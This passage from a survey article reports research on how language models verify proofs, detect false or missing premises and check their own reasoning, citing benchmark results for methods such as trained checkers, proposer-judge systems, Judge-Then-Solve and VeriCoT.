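The table exaggerates the effect of revision, because some good first-round proofs score zero until they are accepted. A fairer measure grades the top-ranked proof for every problem, accepted or not. On this measure, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 135 with 128 first attempts per problem. Another 128 fresh attempts raised the score only to 139, while eight rounds of revision raised it to 180. The eight rounds used many more attempts, and the two set-ups differed in their prompts and acceptance rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising a proof rather than starting again. Still, the second 128 attempts added so little that more fresh attempts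 seem unlikely to have closed the gap. Each revision had an earlier proof in its context, but this evidently didn't prevent progress when the proof was accompanied by specific criticism.

The system that entered the competition accepts a proof only if all 16 reviews give it full marks. On 300 proofs chosen to include many difficult cases, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring full marks from only 14 reviews would have rejected fewer right proofs (59.4%) but accepted more wrong ones (17.0%). Moshkov and colleagues preferred the strict rule because rejecting a right proof only delays the search, while accepting a wrong one ends it with a bad proof.

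Of the 25 proofs that passed, 23 got full marks from the jury, one got 6 out of 7, and one got 0. The proof that got 0 wrongly assumed that columns could be rearranged without affecting the argument, and a counterexample disproved its result. The three versions of Nemotron had each reviewed it eight times, and it got full marks in all 24 reviews. Repeated checking is bad at removing this kind of error, where the writer and its checkers share an unsupported assumption.

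The jury, made up of models from other companies, caught that one. But on the two hardest problems of the 2026 IMO, both the jury and Nemotron's own checkers scored the system's solutions too high, by about two points in total. The official graders gave it one point on each problem. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overscoring to a blind spot shared by the models.

### Learning from the reference solution

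Grading by mathematicians is expensive. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) avoid it in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. A model finds flaws more easily when it can compare a draft with a correct solution, so they run the same model twice on each draft, once with the reference solution and once without. They then train the model to write the reviews it would write with the reference when it doesn't have one, as is the case in use, and add an extra reward for correct verdicts.

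They tested the trained checker on science questions that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had failed in every trial attempt. When Qwen3-8B tried again with no check, it got 1.5% right. Checking by the untrained model raised that to 2.1%, and the trained checker raised it to 21.0%. On slightly less hard questions, the figures were 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%. The gains on maths were smaller, with the trained checker roughly doubling the accuracy achieved with the untrained one.

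The improvement came from more useful comments as well as better verdicts. In a separate maths test, an answer key determined whether each draft was right, so the verdicts were always correct. On the hard problems, adding the untrained model's comments to a bare notice that the solution appeared to be wrong raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and the trained checker's comments added another 3.2.

Whether revising an answer worked better than choosing among new ones also depended on the model that wrote it. With the same number of attempts, revising worked better for the original model and for a model trained to use feedback, but worse for a model trained at length on first answers alone.

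In one of the paper's examples, the draft answer clearly rests on an unsupported assumption. A triangle has sides of 30, 40 and 50, with a square drawn outwards on each side. Extending the outer edges of the squares makes a larger triangle, and the task is to find its shortest altitude. The draft assumed that the larger triangle was equilateral and answered 50. Its sides are parallel to those of the original, so it is also right-angled, and the correct answer is 124. The untrained checker accepted the draft, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption.

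In another example, the trained checker reached the right verdict but gave a reason that makes no sense. The draft had calculated that 140 hours passed between two times. The checker called this figure incorrect, then gave the correct figure as 140 hours. A writer that relied on this criticism might look for an error in the only sound part of the draft.

Proof assistants can provide training labels that don't depend on a model's judgement. One of them, Lean, is a programming language for mathematics in which a program verifies that each step follows from the stated premises. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs in ordinary language, then trained checkers that run without it. These did better on four of five tests than checkers trained on a well-known set of human labels. The improvement may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels, because the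 paper didn't test checkers trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

### Proposing an error, then judging it

Another possible improvement is to check objections before acting on them, since some are invented, like the one about 140 hours. Nie and colleagues split the work between a proposer and a judge. The proposer reads the whole solution, then repeatedly splits it in two and looks for errors in each part. The judge takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if the judge is sufficiently confident that at least one error is serious.

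The same open model was much more reliable at judging a proposed error than at judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, its score for separating the two classes was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors, where 0.5 is chance. The higher score leaves out the difficulty of finding the error, so a better test is the percentage of bad solutions that the complete system rejects. The table gives that percentage when each method may reject at most 5% of the good ones.

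| Problem set | Voting on whole solutions | Proposing and judging | With a trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| H2V | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

On average, dividing the work left people with 46% fewer bad solutions to read than voting did, and 57% fewer when the trained judge was used. Adding more votes couldn't match this, because the benefit soon levelled off. The researchers chose each cut-off using the test results, so on new problems the system might reject more than 5% of good solutions.

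This division suits the cookie problem well. If the proposer writes that the number of jars has no source, the judge only has to look for the number in the question. But a proposer that makes the same assumption may never raise it, and the judge can only confirm errors that the proposer raises.

### What makes a check succeed

How good a checker is depends on more than its training. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models, none specially trained as a checker, to check one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions.

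Question difficulty mainly affected false rejection and had no consistent effect on false acceptance. Checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the draft, and on hard questions that answer is more likely to be wrong. In a sample of false rejections on hard questions, 39% contained a mistake of this kind.

False acceptance depended much more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong answers often contain contradictions, which are easy to spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The draft about Lani's jars follows the same pattern as the strong models' errors. The finding suggests that as the models writing the answers improve, unsupported assumptions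 will make up a larger share of the errors that checkers miss.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but not on every kind of question. On problems of medium difficulty, the two abilities rose together almost linearly. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the most capable checkers, compared with 50% for random guessing. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o also helped little when the model that wrote the answer was strong.

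The models in that study are now old. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 on 888 university-level proofs that experts had marked in detail. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
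| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best of the 11 models at writing undergraduate proofs, but when checking proofs it accepted 62% of the invalid ones. The researchers had deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic checker gave inconsistent verdicts, so these rates are worse than they would be on typical proofs. Still, the ranking shows that a model that is good at writing proofs isn't necessarily as good at checking them, which supports the case for training models to check.

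Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker, starting from a much smaller model that had accepted 61% of the invalid proofs. They used about 2,000 expert reviews and rewarded the checker for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. Most of the reviewed proofs were faulty, which could have taught the checker to reject everything, so they added about 1,200 repaired proofs as good examples. The finished system runs eight checks on each proof and rejects it if any check rejects it. On new proofs it scored 82.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score.

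### Counting re-checks in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models learn in training to check their own work as they write, but this checking seems to correct few errors. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They marked each place where a model reached a possible final answer, and counted the text between one such place and the next as a re-check. Over 90% of re-checks ended with the answer the model already had. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%.

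This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but the counts can't establish it, because a good check should confirm a right answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, and it re-checks every answer three times. If it fixes 3 of its 20 mistakes at the first re-check and changes nothing else, 99% of the 300 re-checks are confirmations and 1% are corrections, yet the model has fixed 15% of its mistakes. A bias would show up in how often the model keeps a wrong answer, but the 90% figure also includes confirmations of right answers.

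The change in accuracy is more informative. What the models wrote after their first answer took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. This measure leaves out any checking the models did before their first answer, when a mistake may be easiest to undo.

Kang and colleagues then trained two models on worked solutions with different numbers of re-checks. Training on solutions that continued to a sixth possible answer made the models 4.05 points more accurate than training on solutions cut off at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better corrections for only 0.3. Wu and Raghunathan saw a similar effect when they trained a writer together with their checker. On hard problems, the share of the writer's first answers that were correct rose from 36.7% to 47.7% with no checker present. Some of the benefit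 of training with checks therefore seems to come from drafts that need less correction.

### Checkers in use

Tests with known answers don't show how often people find a checker's objections useful. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without a critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. CriticGPT was clearly finding real faults, though the two groups of answers weren't chosen in the same way. However, about three-quarters of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating.

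Nie and colleagues used their system on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in each that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The system also helped prove three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics, as the checker in another group's problem-solving system. Human experts have confirmed the proofs.

Academic conferences now use automatic checkers to look for references that a language model made up. After NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero examined all 4,841 accepted papers and found 53 with fabricated citations. ICLR 2026, another large conference, ran an automatic checker on submissions. It rejected papers with confirmed fabrications but reported a significant number of false alarms.

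*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers on references that were either correct or contained one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented paper or a real one with the wrong authors. The last column below is calculated from the reported rates, assuming that one reference in a hundred is bad. In the test, more than half were bad.

| Checker | Bad references flagged | Correct references flagged | Flags that would be right |
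|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the paper's identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 2% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 21% |

The last checker passes a reference to the language model only when the program can't decide. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit. Even then, about four in five flags would be false alarms under this assumption, and a person would have to look at each one.

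With outside information, GPT-5.1 caught more bad references but also raised more false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, so its objection depended on the unsupported assumption that a paper missing from one database doesn't exist. Most of the language models also flagged too many papers that appeared after their training data ended.

These tests cover only the details of a reference, not whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Checking that would require reading the paper. A checker of this kind could catch an invented source for the claim that Lani has five jars, but it would accept a real paper that never mentions her.

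## Experiments that move the check earlier or aim it at the assumptions

Most of the checks described so far begin once a draft exists. If they fail because they start late, a check that runs before or during the writing should do better. Researchers have tested several early checks but have rarely compared them with late checks of the same kind.

### Auditing the premises first

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested Audit-of-Understanding, their method for checking premises before solving a problem, on three small models (Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini). The problems came from GSM8K, MultiArith (arithmetic word problems with several steps) and SVAMP (fourth-grade problems with at most two steps). They compared the audit with chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency (taking the most common answer among 20 solutions) and chain-of-thought decoding (exploring several possible continuations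 without asking for written steps).

With the audit, Mistral-7B solved 48% of the GSM8K problems, 64% of MultiArith and 74% of SVAMP, 4 to 8 points more than with chain-of-thought prompting. Phi-3.5 Mini, the strongest of the three models, gained little.

The largest gain is 45% on MultiArith, over self-consistency with Mistral-7B. If this means 45 percentage points, self-consistency scored only about 19% by voting among 20 solutions, while a single chain of thought scored 56% to 60%. Voting normally does at least as well as a single attempt, so something may have been wrong with this baseline.

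DeepSeek-7B's scores are also odd. With the audit, it solved 90% of GSM8K but only 52% of MultiArith, the simpler test. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern. The paper gives no explanation, but one possible cause is an error in extracting or scoring the answers.

None of the baselines checks a finished draft, so these scores can't show whether an early check works better than a late one. A direct test would have the same model audit the same premises, once before writing an answer and once after. The test problems are also meant to be answerable, and the paper reports only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the audit stops a model from making up a missing number. The gains could come from writing down the relevant facts before answering.

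### Why a fact-checker misses false assumptions

Questions with false or missing premises are a better test. *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025) studies questions in which the user makes the mistake and the model has to avoid adopting it. One example is "Why can bald people grow beards?", which falsely assumes that hair on the head and hair on the face are the same. Bald people can grow beards, so a fact-checker that turns the question into a statement will find nothing wrong.

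One experiment compared fact-checking with detecting false assumptions by running MiniCheck, a fact-checking system, on three sets of questions. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, MiniCheck scored 54.4 F1 even with evidence that people had selected. GPT-4o scored 62.6 with no evidence when asked whether each question contained a false assumption. On (QA)², a set of Google searches, MiniCheck with selected evidence did slightly better than GPT-4o, at 75.7% against 72.3%. The two tasks evidently overlap, but fact-checking alone isn't enough to detect false assumptions.

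Wang and Blanco's own method has GPT-4o list a question's assumptions, including unstated ones, and judge each separately. If any assumption is judged false, the question is treated as invalid. For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", the list includes the false assumption that the fault can erupt. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 score on CREPE and its accuracy on the other two sets. People wrote the FalseQA questions specifically for the test.

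| What GPT-4o judged | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| Each assumption | 71.4 | 69.5 | 82.9 |
| The whole question, with search results | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| Each assumption, with search results | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |

Listing the assumptions raised the score by 7 points on CREPE and 9 on FalseQA when the model had no search results. The model had no new information and checked at the same stage, so the gain came from aiming the check at the assumptions. On (QA)², the list didn't help, and search results did more.

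The method also needs a capable model. When Mistral 7B both listed and judged the assumptions without search results, it was right on 51% of (QA)², which is about chance because half of the questions contain a false assumption. Abdaljalil and colleagues relied on a model of this size to audit itself, but their maths problems were all answerable and so would not have exposed this weakness.

### How often models object

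Other tests measure how often models challenge a faulty premise without being told to look for one. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one request in each pair had a faulty premise. The models pointed out the faulty premise in 49% of the requests that had one and wrongly criticised 0.55% of the sound requests. They could apparently have been much more critical before false alarms became a problem.

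*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions as if the premise were true, 56 percentage points more than a comparable Llama model.

Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, found an even wider range with BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but one vote in three is unlikely to explain a 43-point lead. The spread suggests that developers can train models to object to bad premises, but many haven't done so.

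More reasoning did not reliably improve results, and in several model families it made them worse. Arena suggests that training on reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever it receives. Tong and colleagues have evidence for this from their benchmark of problems with a missing premise, which gives a model 100 for asking for the missing information and 0 for silently inventing it. They trained Qwen3-8B on problems that had no missing information, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84% to 94%, but its score on the missing-premise problems fell from 23 to 9.

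They then trained another version on a set of questions in which about 30% lacked a premise, and rewarded responses according to the benchmark's own ranking. This version scored 52 on the missing-premise problems and 91.5% on GSM8K. Using the benchmark's ranking in training probably raised the missing-premise score, but it can't explain the drop under ordinary training, which didn't use that ranking.

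### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers a faulty question may still have detected the fault. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) looked for signs of this inside 11 models, using maths and programming questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0 when asked for it.

Du and Hu examined how each model represents a question internally before the model writes anything. One pattern separated the impossible questions from the possible ones with an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one linked to refusing harmful requests. In the clearest cases, strengthening or weakening the first pattern changed whether the model treated a question as invalid 33 to 52 points more often than a random change did.

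The models therefore had a usable signal before writing the first word of the draft, but often didn't act on it. Du and Hu limit this conclusion to questions that break a formal rule. A question that leaves out the number of jars breaks no such rule, so the signal for it may be weaker.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found a similar gap in what models write. They gave two open reasoning models questions that lacked necessary information. For 45% of the questions, the DeepSeek model noted in its reasoning that information was missing, but it declined to answer only 19%. For the Qwen model, the figures were 53% and 21%. Both models still answered about 60% of the questions they had recognised as incomplete.

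Gu and colleagues tried three remedies. The first prompted the model to check for missing information before solving the problem. The second trained it with reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete questions. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained it to first state whether the question is answerable, and to stop immediately if it isn't.

| Method | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: declined | DeepSeek: complete questions right | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: declined | Qwen: complete questions right |
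|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Prompt to check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminates the gap between noticing that a question is incomplete and declining to answer it. It also makes the models refuse 5% to 8% of complete questions and lowers their accuracy on complete questions by 4 to 5 percentage points. If answering an incomplete question is as bad as failing to answer a complete one correctly, the method is worthwhile when more than about 7% of questions are incomplete.

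Judge-Then-Solve is the best evidence here that an early check can keep unsupported assumptions out of answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The original models were never told to look for missing information, even after writing a draft, so the experiment doesn't compare an early check with a late one. Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced much of the gain without requiring the model to check first. The original models had often noticed the missing information before answering, so early detection wasn't enough, whereas Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to act on its objection, much as a filter would.

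A badly designed early check can make a model's answers worse. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B, a very small model, to label each question "ANSWER", "ASK" or "REJECT" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This result comes from one prompt on one model, so it is weak evidence about early checks in general.

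### Checking each equation as it appears

A check can also run while the model is writing, before a mistake has had much effect on later steps. Madiraju's experiments suggest why this could matter. Gemma-4-E2B still reached the right answer 98% of the time when Madiraju deleted a value from late in its working, but only 35% of the time when the value was replaced with a wrong one. The model flagged only about a third of the wrong values, so it usually carried on from a number it could have checked against the problem.

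Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used a program to check for such errors while the model keeps writing. The program picks out each completed equation and calculates both sides, using sample values for any variables. When the two sides disagree, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a short message that begins with "Wait" and usually gives the two conflicting values. The model then continues from there. The program can interrupt it up to three times per question.

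They tested this on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. The last column compares answers in which the program found a failed equation with answers from the unchecked model in which it would have found one.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
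| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

The gains are modest, but they require little extra computation. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text, each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and an interruption typically discarded only a few tokens. Accuracy on unflagged answers didn't change measurably, so the improvement seems to come from the interruptions.

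The program interrupted 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of that model's unchecked answers were wrong, so it must have flagged many answers that would have been right. Some of these flags may be false alarms, since the program ignores special conditions in the problem. Others may have caught real mistakes that the model would have corrected anyway.

It's unclear how much of the gain depends on checking early. Elimelech and colleagues also ran the same program on finished answers from the unchecked model, and it flagged a similar share, so it can find these errors just as well afterwards. They didn't test whether telling the model about the errors at that point would have worked as well, although the model would have had more to rewrite. They also didn't try the word "Wait" without the calculation. The word alone might have produced some of the gain, given how much it helped in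 *Self-Correction Bench*.

The failed equation stays in the context, so this repairs a single step. Even with the error still there, the model recovered often enough to raise accuracy.

Although the program checks the work within moments of an unsupported assumption, it would still miss the assumption because it tests only the arithmetic. It checks each equation without looking at the question, and it skips equations that look like definitions, such as one with a single symbol on the left. If the model wrote "n = 5" for the number of jars, the program would ignore that equation, then confirm that 55 ÷ 5 = 11. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that correct calculations from a mistaken premise can pass unnoticed.

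### Tracing each step to its source

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) starts after the model has finished its reasoning and examines what each step depends on. It does this with a language model and a solver, a program that determines whether one logical formula follows from others.

In their example, a document says that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and a model has written its reasoning in four steps.

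VeriCoT checks the steps in order. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and the solver checks whether the formula follows from what VeriCoT has already established. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from Charlie's birth year alone, so the language model proposes a supporting premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and labels it as common sense. The solver then confirms that the premise doesn't contradict anything established earlier and that the step now follows. For the rule about benefits, the language model finds a supporting premise in the document and labels it as coming from there.

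A step can fail because it contradicts what came before, because it can't be translated into logic, or because it is "ungrounded", meaning that VeriCoT found no adequate premise for it. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure in the tests. This suggests that unsupported assumptions are common in models' reasoning, although VeriCoT can also miss a premise that exists.

"Lani has 5 jars" should fail as ungrounded, because the number can't be inferred from the question or from common sense. So a late check of premises has a good chance of catching an assumption that an early check of equations would miss. This suggests that what a check examines can matter as much as when it runs, but the two methods were tested on different tasks with different models, so the comparison isn't controlled. To separate the two factors, researchers would have to run the same premise check and the same equation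 check both during writing and afterwards.

VeriCoT's weak point is that a language model supplies the premises. The model could supply "Lani has 5 jars" as common sense, and the solver would accept the premise because it contradicts nothing. In an optional step, a language model judges whether each premise is acceptable. In the tests, it approved 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset, and 87% to 96% of those attributed to a text. Because these judgments also come from a language model, they can't rule out errors that both the judge and the model supplying the premises would miss.

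Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Test | All answers: right | Answers that passed | Passed answers: right | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
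| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |

VeriCoT filters answers well on the logic puzzles, where a right answer was five times as likely to pass as a wrong one. On the biomedical questions, it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. It also rejects most right answers outside the puzzles, although some of those rejections may be justified, because a right answer can rest on an unsupported premise.

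The method depends on searching for premises. Without that search, only 3.3% of the puzzle answers, 2.9% of the biomedical answers and 0.6% of the tax answers passed. Most ordinary reasoning leaves some premises unstated, so a checker that applies strict logic without filling them in rejects nearly everything. Language models that judge the reasoning directly can accept too much. Madiraju deleted a necessary step from worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed, and they still passed 78% to 99% of the solutions. Passing a solution is defensible when a reader can infer the missing step, but such a check reveals little about what the answer depends on.

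Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT for repair, by giving the model its reasoning, the premises and the errors found, and asking for a revision. The share of answers that passed VeriCoT's check rose from 45% to 60% on the puzzles, from 25% to 33% on the biomedical questions and from 15% to 25% on tax law. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on the puzzles, and rose only from 81.4% to 82.0% on the biomedical questions and from 80.0% to 81.4% on tax law. Revision helped the model give reasons that VeriCoT could trace to a source, but did little to help it reach the right answer.
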